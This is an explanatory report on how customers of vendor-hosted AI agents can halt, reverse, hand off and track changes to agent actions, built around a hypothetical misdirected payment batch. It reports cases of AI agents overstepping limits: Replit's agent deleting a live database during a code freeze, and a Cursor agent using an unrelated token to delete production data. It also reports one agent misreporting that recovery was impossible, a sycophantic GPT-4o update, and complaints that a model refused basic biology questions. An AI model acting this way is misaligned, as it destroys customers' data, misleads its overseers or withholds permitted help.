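Other companies have no public way to add the feature to their own services, which is a more important limit for a customer of a vendor-hosted payment service. ERNW notes one indirect route, for organisations that send their traffic through a separate Microsoft security product. Otherwise, a payment company that accepts Entra's tokens would normally keep accepting a token until it expired.

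Support for early revocation is also limited when an agent signs in with its own account rather than a person's. Microsoft calls this kind of account a workload identity, meaning an identity for software. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, early revocation of these identities works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, and only for applications that an organisation runs for its own business. Microsoft also excludes other companies' hosted applications from the access policies that customers can set for workload identities. With the newer agent identities, a customer can use a policy to deny new tokens to agents from outside vendors. But if their tokens behave like ordinary ones, an agent that already has a token could keep using it.

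The delay also depends on how an administrator withdraws a permission. Microsoft's list of events that trigger early revocation includes disabling an account but not removing one of the account's roles. ERNW raised this gap without testing it. Microsoft warns that a change in group membership can take up to a day to take effect, and recommends revoking the user's sessions if the change is urgent. An administrator who removed only the agent's right to make payments might therefore stop the agent later than one who disabled its account.

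Microsoft allows these tokens to last up to 28 hours because it expects to be able to revoke them early. ERNW found such long-lived tokens at only seven of the 33 services, and customers can restore the usual lifetime by setting how often users must sign in. Without that setting, an agent could keep its access for the rest of the day after an event that Microsoft does not list as a trigger for revocation.

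Many browser-based applications also issue their own session token after the user signs in. Entra cannot revoke that token directly, so only the application can end the session early. Customers can have Entra remove users from connected applications automatically, but Microsoft states that this process typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, and in most cases the batch would finish before the next run.

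### Blocking the payments where they arrive

A receiving system can refuse a request immediately if it makes the decision itself. For example, some organisations allow access only from certain network addresses, and the four Microsoft services that ERNW tested keep their own copy of that rule. When ERNW used a token from a forbidden address, all four services refused it immediately in every measurement. They did not need to wait for a message from Entra because they could check the address on each request.

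By the same principle, an administrator of the payment system could help the finance manager by disabling the account that the agent uses there, or by setting the system to refuse the agent's requests, even while the agent's token is still valid. Microsoft also advises customers to make sure their applications can reject unexpired tokens. This way of stopping the batch depends least on the vendor, provided that the customer runs the payment system or has an administrator's account on it.

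Such a block would hold back the correct payments along with the wrong ones, and would interrupt any colleagues whose work depends on the same account. It would also leave the batch in the vendor's queue, so someone would still have to cancel the original task. Otherwise, if the vendor's software retries failed payments, the run could resume as soon as the administrator restored access.

If another company runs the receiving system and the customer has no administrator's account on it, the customer can only contact that company or the vendor. To stop any of the payments, support staff would have less than five minutes to answer, confirm that the caller has authority over the account, find the right job among those of many customers and reach an engineer who can halt it. A request to the vendor is more likely to work for an agent that runs for hours or days, or for a batch that the vendor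 has scheduled but not yet started.

### How quickly organisations think they could halt an AI system

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, asked more than 3,400 people working in those fields around the world how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% expected it to take longer.

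In ISACA's separate results for Europe, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt a system, and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour. In *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, the trade publication IDM reports that 39% of respondents to the same poll did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system.

The poll recorded what people believed, and ISACA did not time any shutdowns. Some respondents who answered "don't know" may have colleagues who do know, since auditors do not normally operate agents. The question also concerned security incidents and AI systems in general, so the results cannot show whether customers of vendor-hosted services are slower to shut systems down than organisations that run their own software.

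An organisation that halted its payments agent in 30 minutes would be in the fastest group in the European results, but the finance manager's batch would have finished 20 minutes earlier.

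## Who can reverse an action once it has taken effect?

By the time the finance manager's stop took effect, the agent had released 720 payments, 180 of them to the wrong account. Stopping the agent does not recover those 180 payments, and most of the people who can recover them work for other organisations.

Replacing current data with an earlier saved copy can reverse changes to a ledger or a customer list. Reversing a payment that has reached another bank requires a compensating action, such as a refund, because the customer cannot restore that bank's database.

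Some effects are irreversible. If an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, the company can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient may already have read it. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no such remedy if it leaks its staff's salaries.

The payment run could have all of these effects. The ledger shows 720 invoices as paid, 180 payments are in a stranger's account, and the agent may have emailed a notice of each payment to whatever address was on the supplier's record. Each system has to be corrected separately, because restoring the ledger does not return any money, recovering the money does not correct the ledger, and neither withdraws an email. If the accounts staff correct the ledger before the banks confirm which payments have come back, they will have to correct it again.

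### What a restored backup erases

A full backup is a copy of the whole database at one moment, so restoring it discards everything recorded afterwards. Suppose the last backup of the ledger ran at 2 a.m. and the payment run began at 3 p.m. Restoring the backup would remove the wrong entries, but also the records of 540 correct payments and 13 hours of other people's work, including new invoices and customers' receipts. The ledger would then show all 720 invoices as unpaid, although the money had left the bank. If someone then restarted the agent, it could pay them all again.

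More frequent copies reduce the loss. Replit, a platform where people build and host software by instructing an AI agent, keeps a continuous history of each customer's live database, for seven days by default. A customer can restore the database to any second in that period. Going back to the second before the payment run would keep the day's earlier work, but would still erase the 540 correct entries and anything colleagues recorded later.

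A restore can be hard to undo. Replit warns customers to check the time before confirming a restore to a chosen second, because afterward they can go back further but not forward again. Replit also offers daily backups. Restoring one does not delete the data it replaces, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to help recover that data.

Replit's customers can first view the earlier data without changing anything. For the payment run, the accounts staff could use such a view to see what the 180 records contained before the batch and correct only those. This takes longer than restoring the whole database, but it leaves everyone else's work unchanged.

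The manager may not have permission to reverse an action. In an organisation's shared apps, Replit allows people with the Editor, Publisher or Owner access level to restore a database, but not those with read-only access. A manager who only approves actions could easily have read-only access.

Backups also expire. Railway, which hosts software and databases, lets customers schedule their own backups. Railway's *Backups* states that the company keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If nobody noticed an error for five weeks, only a monthly copy could predate it, and restoring that copy would discard at least five weeks of later records.

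### UniSuper's private cloud, May 2024

The best-known deletion by a cloud company removed a private cloud on Google's computers where UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems. No AI agent was involved. *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (Google Cloud, 2024) reports that Google's staff set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool therefore gave it a fixed one-year term, after which Google's system deleted it. Google normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper received no warning because it had not requested this one.

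UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations to protect against outages, but the deletion removed both copies. This kind of duplication helps if one data centre catches fire, but not if a single command applies to both locations.

UniSuper's separate backups survived, though UniSuper and Google described them differently. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) credited backups held with "an additional service provider". Later that month, Google wrote that the surviving backups were in Google Cloud Storage, in the same region as the deleted systems, and also credited third-party backup software. On its page, UniSuper now directs readers to Google's account for clarification. If Google's account is right, at least some of the surviving backups were held by the company that had deleted the originals, in a different service that the deletion did not reach.

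Staff from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. When service first returned, members could see their balances, but the figures were out of date, according to CIO's *Google Cloud Accidentally Deletes Australian Superannuation Fund’s Data*. TechSpot dates the full restoration to 15 May.

### The database deleted by Replit's agent, July 2025

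Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent when the agent deleted the app's live database without anyone's approval. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, according to SaaStr.

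The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr writes that this nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent did not have access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit's public documentation, quoted by The Stack, accurately described a rollback feature that returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and discarded all later changes, including those to the database. A customer should therefore check the vendor's documentation or ask its staff whether an action is reversible, rather than rely on the agent that carried it out.

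Lemkin got the data back, but accounts differ on who restored it. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback himself. The magazine Fast Company, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's system carried it out.

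A third company, the database provider Neon, probably held the working copy. Two months before the deletion, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), published on Neon's website, explained that Replit's rollback feature relied on Neon's technology. Neon recorded every change to a customer's data and typically kept that history for up to seven days. To preview an earlier version of an app, Replit asked Neon for a "branch", a separate version of the database as it stood at a chosen moment. Neon could create one almost instantly because a branch initially shares the stored data and needs new storage only for later changes. The customer could try the old version without affecting the live one, and Replit swapped in the branch only if the customer decided to go back.

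SaaStr reports that within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced separate development and live databases, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. Replit still runs its customers' live databases on Neon, so a customer who needs to restore one depends on both companies.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, and it kept its database on Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the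 live data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything.

Railway stored the backups that Crane could see in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Crane's team restored it, then spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while drivers were arriving to collect cars.

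The old copy also didn't match the records at Stripe, the company that processed customers' payments, because nobody had rolled those back. PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware reports. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Railway keeps its own offsite "disaster backups" of customers' data, whether or not customers set up backups themselves. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used, but PocketOS could not reach it and only Railway could restore it.

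Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command through Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API. This is sensible because agents mostly work through APIs, where a safeguard that exists only on a website has no effect.

Other Railway customers got different answers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether Railway had any copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The public thread ends there, so it is unclear whether the data was later recovered. If Railway held disaster backups for that customer too, the employee either did not know about them or did not offer them.

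After Railway published its account of the PocketOS recovery, a children's science education business asked for the same help. Someone had run a command in its database that erased bookings, customer details and financial records. The request was refused in the reply marked as the solution in docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which was part of Railway's infrastructure, whereas this command had changed the contents of a volume that was still intact. Railway could not undo such a command unless the customer had made backups.

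Both businesses had lost their data, but Railway's safeguards covered only one kind of loss. An agent with access to a database can cause either kind. A customer that relies on the vendor's private copies may not learn whether they cover its case until after the loss, unless its contract provides for restoration.

### Reversing a batch payment

The agent sent 100 of the finance manager's 180 wrong payments through the ACH network, which carries batches of payments between US bank accounts, and the other 80 through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service.

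Nacha, which writes the ACH network's rules, allows the paying company or its bank to start a reversal, a new entry that takes the same amount back out of the recipient's account. According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, the reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settles.

The company also needs a reason that Nacha accepts. A duplicate payment, a wrong amount and a wrong recipient all qualify, as do some errors in dates and certain wages paid to someone who has left the company. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* includes an incorrect account number in its own list, so the 100 payments should qualify. The recipient does not have to authorise the reversal, according to Stockman Bank, but the company must make a reasonable attempt to notify them by the day it settles (The Clearing House, 2021).

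Reversing the whole file of payments would be quicker to request, but it would also take money back from suppliers whom the agent had paid correctly. According to a comparison by Macha, a payments association, a company reversing a file must act within 24 hours of discovering the error and usually has to send a corrected file too. The network's rules do not apply the 24-hour limit to single payments, but Stockman Bank imposes it on its customers. The finance manager should therefore request 100 separate reversals the same day.

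Taking back the correct payments as a precaution could also bring a penalty. Nacha can treat a wilful or reckless breach of its rules as "egregious" if it involves at least 500 entries, or several entries worth at least $500,000 in total. The heaviest sanction is a fine of up to $500,000 per occurrence and an order to the company's bank to suspend the company from sending payments. An honest mistake would not count as egregious, but an agent with permission to issue reversals automatically could reach 500 entries in minutes.

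The recipient's bank can return a reversal that arrives late or was made for a reason not on Nacha's list. For a business account, the bank has until the opening of business on the second banking day after the reversal settles to return it. A consumer can dispute an improper reversal for about 60 days. The bank's general power to return entries is broader. Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) contains a general rule that a recipient's bank may return an entry "for any reason", subject to listed exceptions.

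The more likely obstacle is that the money has already left the account. Stockman Bank notes that the recipient's bank does not have to process a reversal if it would overdraw the account or if the account is closed. The reversal must match the original payment amount, so the company cannot use one to recover only what is left. If a stranger received $10,000 and spent $1,000, a reversal for $10,000 could fail with $9,000 still in the account. The company may try again after a failure for insufficient funds, but The Clearing House states that the new attempt must also arrive within the original five banking days.

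The company's bank can also ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains that since October 2024 the company's bank has been able to ask for any reason, provided that it agrees to cover any loss the recipient's bank suffers by complying. The recipient's bank can refuse, but since April 2025 it has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days. That is twice as long as the period for a reversal, so a company that waits for the answer before reversing the payment could lose its right to do so.

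A different rule can help if somebody redirected the payments deliberately, for instance by editing a supplier's bank details while the batch was in the queue. If the recipient's bank suspects that a payment is fraudulent, it may return it without waiting for a request. It has no duty to do so, and it normally has only until the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. The finance manager has good reason to report suspected fraud at once, because the recipient's bank may have no other sign of it.

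Some vendors of hosted services send customers' payments through their own bank, so the finance manager would probably have to ask the vendor to start the reversals. Five banking days is enough time for the vendor's support staff to respond, but the few minutes available for stopping the run are not.

### Reversing an instant payment

FedNow operates at all hours and gives recipients full access to their money immediately. A recipient's bank that accepts a FedNow payment must credit the recipient's account immediately under a federal regulation, *12 C.F.R. § 210.44*. Visions Federal Credit Union warns its members in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number* that such payments are "final and irrevocable". If a member supplies the wrong account number, there is no guarantee of getting the money back.

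A bank can use a standard FedNow message to request the return of a payment, and the recipient's bank can use another to send the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) classify that second message as a payment order. The original payment therefore stands, and the money comes back only if the recipient's bank makes a new payment. The company's bank can request a return on the finance manager's behalf, but it has no equivalent of the ACH reversal that would let it take the money back itself. The recipient's bank has already credited its customer, so it may be reluctant to return anything without that customer's consent.

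If all 100 ACH reversals succeed and nobody returns an instant payment, the company recovers 100 of the 180 payments, or 56%. If 15 of the reversals fail because the money is gone, but recipients voluntarily return 20 of the 80 instant payments, the company recovers 105. If it misses the five-day deadline, it has no right to reverse any of the 180 and depends on other banks and their customers to return the money.

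The suppliers who should have received those 180 payments are still waiting. The company may have to pay them before it knows how much it will recover, and the new payments need the correct bank details and another approval.

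## Who can send the decision to a person or another supplier?

The finance manager's stop held back 480 payments that suppliers are owed and still expect. The company's accounts staff, a different model or another vendor's service now has to handle the rest of the batch in place of the vendor's agent. Any of them can take over only if four conditions hold.

- The customer can take the case out of the vendor's process. Here that means cancelling the original task, so that the agent does not pay the same suppliers later.
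- The customer has the data in a form that someone else can use. A list of names and amounts is not enough to pay anyone without the invoices and bank details.
- A trained person, or a substitute system that the customer has already tested, is available.
- Whoever takes over has permission to depart from the system's result. A clerk who may only re-enter what the agent proposed would repeat its mistakes.

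The vendor's design largely determines whether a customer can withdraw a case and export its data. Staffing and permission are mostly up to the customer, which can fail to provide them even when the software allows the transfer.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021, Mary Louis applied to rent an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. The property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, used a tenant-screening service called SafeRent, which scored each applicant between 200 and 800, mainly from credit and eviction records. The landlord chose the minimum score, and SafeRent then told the landlord in a report whether to accept the applicant, accept with conditions or decline.

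Metropolitan rejected Louis on 27 May because of her score. On 6 July, Louis offered two landlord references and employment references to show that she had paid rent on time for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied four minutes later that it did not hear appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

That wording comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2022), which Louis filed with a second tenant, Monica Douglas, and a local non-profit. SafeRent repeated it in its court brief, and the judge, Kelley (2023), repeated it in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*. Kelley had to take the complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the order is not a finding that Metropolitan could not override the score.

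The evidence suggests that a landlord could send the decision to a person. Douglas applied to a different landlord, Corcoran Management Company, which also used SafeRent and also rejected her. Her first appeal failed, although she described more than 26 years of good history with one landlord. A housing group helped her write a second appeal in September 2021, and Corcoran eventually accepted her. Because of the delay, Douglas stayed until mid-November in a home she had wanted to leave after a shooting there.

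SafeRent Solutions (2022) used Douglas's case in its defence, arguing that landlords make the housing decisions and choose whether to make exceptions to their minimum scores. Metropolitan Management Group (2022) described the score as one part of its own decision-making. Both positions are hard to reconcile with an email that told an applicant the manager "cannot override" the result. Metropolitan's policy of not hearing appeals was the more likely obstacle.

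Even with permission, Metropolitan's staff would have had little information on which to base a decision. According to the *Amended Complaint*, SafeRent gave landlords the score but not the detailed credit and eviction information behind it, did not disclose how it weighted each factor, and did not let landlords change the formula. An employee at another property wrote that staff waited for a passing score and "really don't need to know anything else". A leasing agent with only the score could still have considered Louis's references, but could not have compared them with whatever had lowered her score.

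The lawsuit was about discrimination, and the missing appeal was only background. The tenants argued that the score had a disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantaged some groups more than others without adequate justification. They alleged that it relied heavily on credit history, where Black and Hispanic applicants score lower on average. It also ignored housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay much of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. Kelley allowed the housing discrimination claims against both companies to proceed but dismissed the consumer protection claims against SafeRent.

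SafeRent settled in March 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required it to pay up to $2.275 million: $1.175 million for the affected applicants, the costs of running the settlement and awards to Louis and Douglas, and up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement that November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* describes it as resolving the claims against Metropolitan too, but the agreement names only SafeRent as the settling defendant, and the court's *Final Approval Order* (2024) dismisses only the claims against SafeRent.

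The settlement also bars SafeRent, for five years, from giving landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation when they use its "affordable" scoring model. SafeRent must instead give them a report with the underlying information. To get a score from one of the other models, a landlord must certify that the applicant does not currently use a voucher. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders only with a model that the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation acceptable to both sides, has found valid for them.

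These terms return the decision to the landlord, who receives some of the data needed to make it. They do not require the landlord to hear appeals or train anyone to assess them. SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, so a landlord could replace one automatic cut-off with another.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

A customer whose supplier disappears needs a substitute, regardless of how good the supplier's decisions were. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export-control order covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed the Commerce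 Department had sent the order.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American companies with only American staff therefore lost access too.

Customers had at most a few hours' notice, and only if they saw the news. A user's log on software developer Willison's (2026) blog shows requests to Fable 5 failing at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

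A customer whose own software called Fable 5 could perhaps switch models just by changing the name in a settings file. Customers of vendor-hosted applications often have no such setting. For example, when Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze agents, HubSpot selected the model automatically. If a vendor that works this way loses access to a model, it chooses the replacement, and the customer may not know about the change.

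In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check sales platforms, coding tools and customer workflows that might call the suspended models indirectly. It also recommends checking aliases, which are general names that can point to a particular model, and fallback rules, which determine where requests go when a model fails. An application set to use the newest model automatically could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone at the company choosing it.

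Greenberg Traurig also warned that switching to another model does not remove the need for a compliance review. For instance, a bank may have promised its clients that it would validate any model that handles their data. Switching automatically keeps the work going but can break that promise, while waiting for a review stops the work. The customer has to choose between these options for each task before the model fails, because the failure may happen when no one is at work to decide.

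The amount of work that stopped is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but does not estimate how many business processes depended on it. Requests to the two models failed, so an agent halfway through a task could have left it partly done. A substitute that restarted the task might then repeat a payment or send a second email.

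This was an unusually easy test because Anthropic had released Fable 5 to customers only three days earlier, so few companies could have built and tested much around it. Most customers who needed a substitute could return to whatever they had used before the release. A company that had relied on one model for a year would have a harder time, particularly if the model it used previously had been retired.

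The obvious substitute came from the same supplier. Switching to it worked because the order applied to only two of Anthropic's models. An order against the company, or an outage affecting all its models, would have required a switch to a competitor. Only nine of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index let users choose among model providers.

### What changed when Fable 5 returned

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

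The service returned with new safeguards from Anthropic that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to Opus 4.8, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would also go to Opus 4.8 and said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. Some users complained that the returning model now refused basic biology questions. Others objected to a planned limit on how much of their subscription they could spend on it. Anthropic postponed the limit until after 12 July.

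Opus 4.8 could therefore do part of the work for a customer who had selected Fable 5. For casual use this is better than a refusal. But when a company has tested its agent with one model, two models now share the task, and the vendor decides which requests go to each. Tests from before 12 June would no longer cover the whole system, so a careful customer would have had to test once when leaving Fable 5 and again before going back.

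Similar withdrawals may follow. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in late July that would make developers able to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. This power could prevent serious harm, and it would make a tested substitute more valuable to customers.

### The Kronos outage, December 2021

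In an older failure, customers lost access to their data as well as the software. Many hospitals, companies and public bodies used Kronos, a timekeeping and payroll service that its owner, UKG, hosted on a private cloud. On 11 December 2021, UKG discovered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. UKG warned customers that recovery could take several weeks and advised them to make other arrangements. It restored the main functions for all affected customers in late January 2022, about six weeks after the attack.

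Employers did not need permission to run payroll another way, and many had staff who knew how, but they often lacked the record of hours worked because it was in Kronos. Some collected hours on paper or in spreadsheets. Others repeated the amounts from an earlier pay period and corrected them later.

Repeating an old payment gets money to people quickly, but the amount can be badly wrong. Suppose an employer copies the pay from a week when a nurse worked 36 hours at $30 an hour, but the nurse worked 48 hours in the week of the outage. The nurse would be short by 12 hours' pay, or $360, before any overtime premium. A colleague who worked less than usual would be overpaid and later have to return the excess.

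Customers who lost Fable 5 were better off than the Kronos customers because a model company mostly processes data that the customer also keeps elsewhere. Another model could take over the same files that evening. A customer whose agent stores its task history, memory or approvals only on the vendor's platform would be closer to the hospitals' position. An employer that exported hours every week to a file outside Kronos would have had at most one week of records to reconstruct.

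### What EU law requires

The European Union has two laws that make leaving a vendor easier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and other hosted services a right to switch to another supplier or to their own machines. Under Article 25, a contract can require at most two months' notice. The vendor then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running. If the vendor shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, vendors may no longer charge for switching.

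These periods suit a planned departure. A customer that gave two months' notice on 12 June 2026 and then took 30 days to move would have finished on 11 September, ten weeks after Fable 5 came back.

The Act also requires less from vendors of finished applications, whose customers have the least technical control over their software, than from companies that rent out servers and storage. The latter must take reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results from the same type of service elsewhere. The vendor of a hosted application must provide open interfaces and, where no common standard applies, export the customer's data in a commonly used, machine-readable format. It can withhold material that its intellectual property rights or trade secrets protect.

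Since January 2025, Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. They have to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and document, test and periodically review the plan. Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the vendor keeps providing the service.

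DORA comes much closer to what a customer needed on 12 June, because it makes the firm prepare before anything goes wrong. But the transition period depends on the vendor being able and allowed to continue. Anthropic could not lawfully have offered foreign customers another month of Fable 5, whatever their contracts said. DORA also covers only the financial sector, so a manufacturer's finance manager would have no duty to prepare and probably no plan.

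Neither law solves the problem of moving an agent built around one model. A company can export its invoices, instructions and logs, but the same instructions may produce different results with another model. Over months of use, staff adjust the wording, the examples and the limits for automatic approval to suit how the original model responds. The software that coordinates the agent's steps usually belongs to the vendor, so the company can't take it to another supplier.

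The company can check a substitute model by testing it on old work. Suppose it gives the substitute 1,200 invoices from a past batch, and the substitute proposes the same payment as the current model for 98% of them. A person then has to find out which model was right about the other 24. Some of the matching payments also need checking, because both models can make the same mistake. DORA requires firms to test their exit plans but sets no figure for how closely a substitute must match. Each update to either model makes the test result less reliable, so the company has to repeat the test for as long as it wants to be able to switch.

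### Paying the remaining suppliers by hand

The finance manager has no tested second model. Once the vendor confirms that the original task has ended, the manager gives the 480 held payments to the accounts staff.

A clerk can check suppliers' bank details against the invoices and enter 40 payments an hour, so the 480 payments take 12 hours. The agent would have sent them in four minutes. If one clerk starts at 3 p.m., stops at 5 p.m. and works from nine to five without a break the next day, the last payment goes out at 11 a.m. on the third day. If the company still employs three people who know how to do the work, they could finish in four hours.

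The staff also have to deal with the 180 suppliers whose money the agent has already sent to the wrong account. Paying them again at the same rate would add 4.5 hours, for a total of 16.5 hours.

Better data would help more than extra staff. If the company has its own record of the accounts it paid last time, it can compare them with the 480 held payments in a few seconds. Suppose the 360 correct payments all match. The finance manager can approve those as a group and send them through the bank's own website. A clerk then has 120 payments to examine, which takes three hours instead of the 12 needed for all 480. A supplier that had genuinely changed banks would also fail to match, so the clerk should phone the supplier about each of the 120. The number should come from an earlier invoice, because whoever altered the bank details may have altered the phone number too. Those calls could easily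 take longer than the three hours.

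## What can the vendor change or switch off without the manager?

The vendor can change the model, the agent's default settings or the checks on each request without the finance manager's consent. It may do so while the accounts staff are correcting the suppliers' bank details, before the manager approves next month's batch and lets the agent run again.

| What the vendor does | Effect on a workflow the manager has already approved | Usual warning |
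|---|---|---|
| Updates the model or the software around it | The same instructions can produce different payments | Release notes, sometimes after the change |
| Retires a model | Requests fail, or the vendor sends them to a replacement | Weeks or months |
| Changes a default setting | A customer who never chose a setting gets the new one | A notice to administrators |
| Filters requests as they arrive | One step fails, or another model handles it | None for the individual request |
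| Suspends the account | Every task stops, including any that are half finished | A day, or none |

Customers often benefit from these powers. A vendor uses them to fix security flaws, for example, or to cut off a thief who has stolen a customer's access token. But any warning usually goes to an administrator rather than the manager who approved the task.

### Updates and retirements

AI companies usually offer a model under both an alias, which can move to a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. A customer whose own software calls the model can use the dated name to stay on that version. In a vendor-hosted application, the vendor normally chooses which name to use.

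Vendors also retire fixed versions. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model would fail. Microsoft's minimum was also 60 days for the generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, while Amazon promised six months for models on Bedrock. A company that runs one payment batch a month could compare a replacement with the old model on two batches in 60 days, or on six in Amazon's notice period. Vendors can revise their documentation, so these promises protect a customer less than a notice period in a signed contract.

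A model company sends its notices to its own customers. If the finance manager's vendor buys the model from another company, the vendor gets the notice, and the manager hears about it only if the vendor passes it on.

Azure customers could choose in advance how to handle model updates. They could move to each new default version, with at least two weeks' notice from Microsoft, or keep the old version until it expired and then move. They could also refuse all automatic updates, in which case their application would stop working on the retirement date. For a payments agent, stopping is probably safest, because a late payment is easier to correct than one sent to the wrong recipient. A clinic that sends appointment reminders might prefer switching to an untested model over having the reminders stop.

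Changing a default affects the customers who never made a choice, as when Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models for most commercial Copilot customers.

### Changes that nobody announced

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later acknowledged that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI had released the update after automated tests and a trial with some users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

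ChatGPT's users had not changed any instruction or setting when the update took effect. If a similar update reached an agent that reviews expense claims, the agent might start accepting weaker excuses for missing receipts, and a rising approval rate could be the only sign. A business whose own software called a fixed version of the model would probably have avoided this particular update.

A fixed model version gives less protection against faults in the computers that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8% of those requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

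If the payments agent had made one request to Sonnet 4 for each of its 1,200 payments, about 10 requests would have gone to the wrong servers at the initial rate, and 192 at the worst hour's rate. A customer could have fared much better or worse than average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Misrouted requests could still get good answers, which made the fault harder to notice.

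Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to customers' conversations, which slowed the investigation. Most customers would want those rules, but they make the vendor rely more on customers to report changes.

### Filters and suspended accounts

A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers while the model is running. The safeguards that sent some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 worked this way. A filter checks the content of a request and normally has no information about who approved the task, so the finance manager's consent does not change the result.

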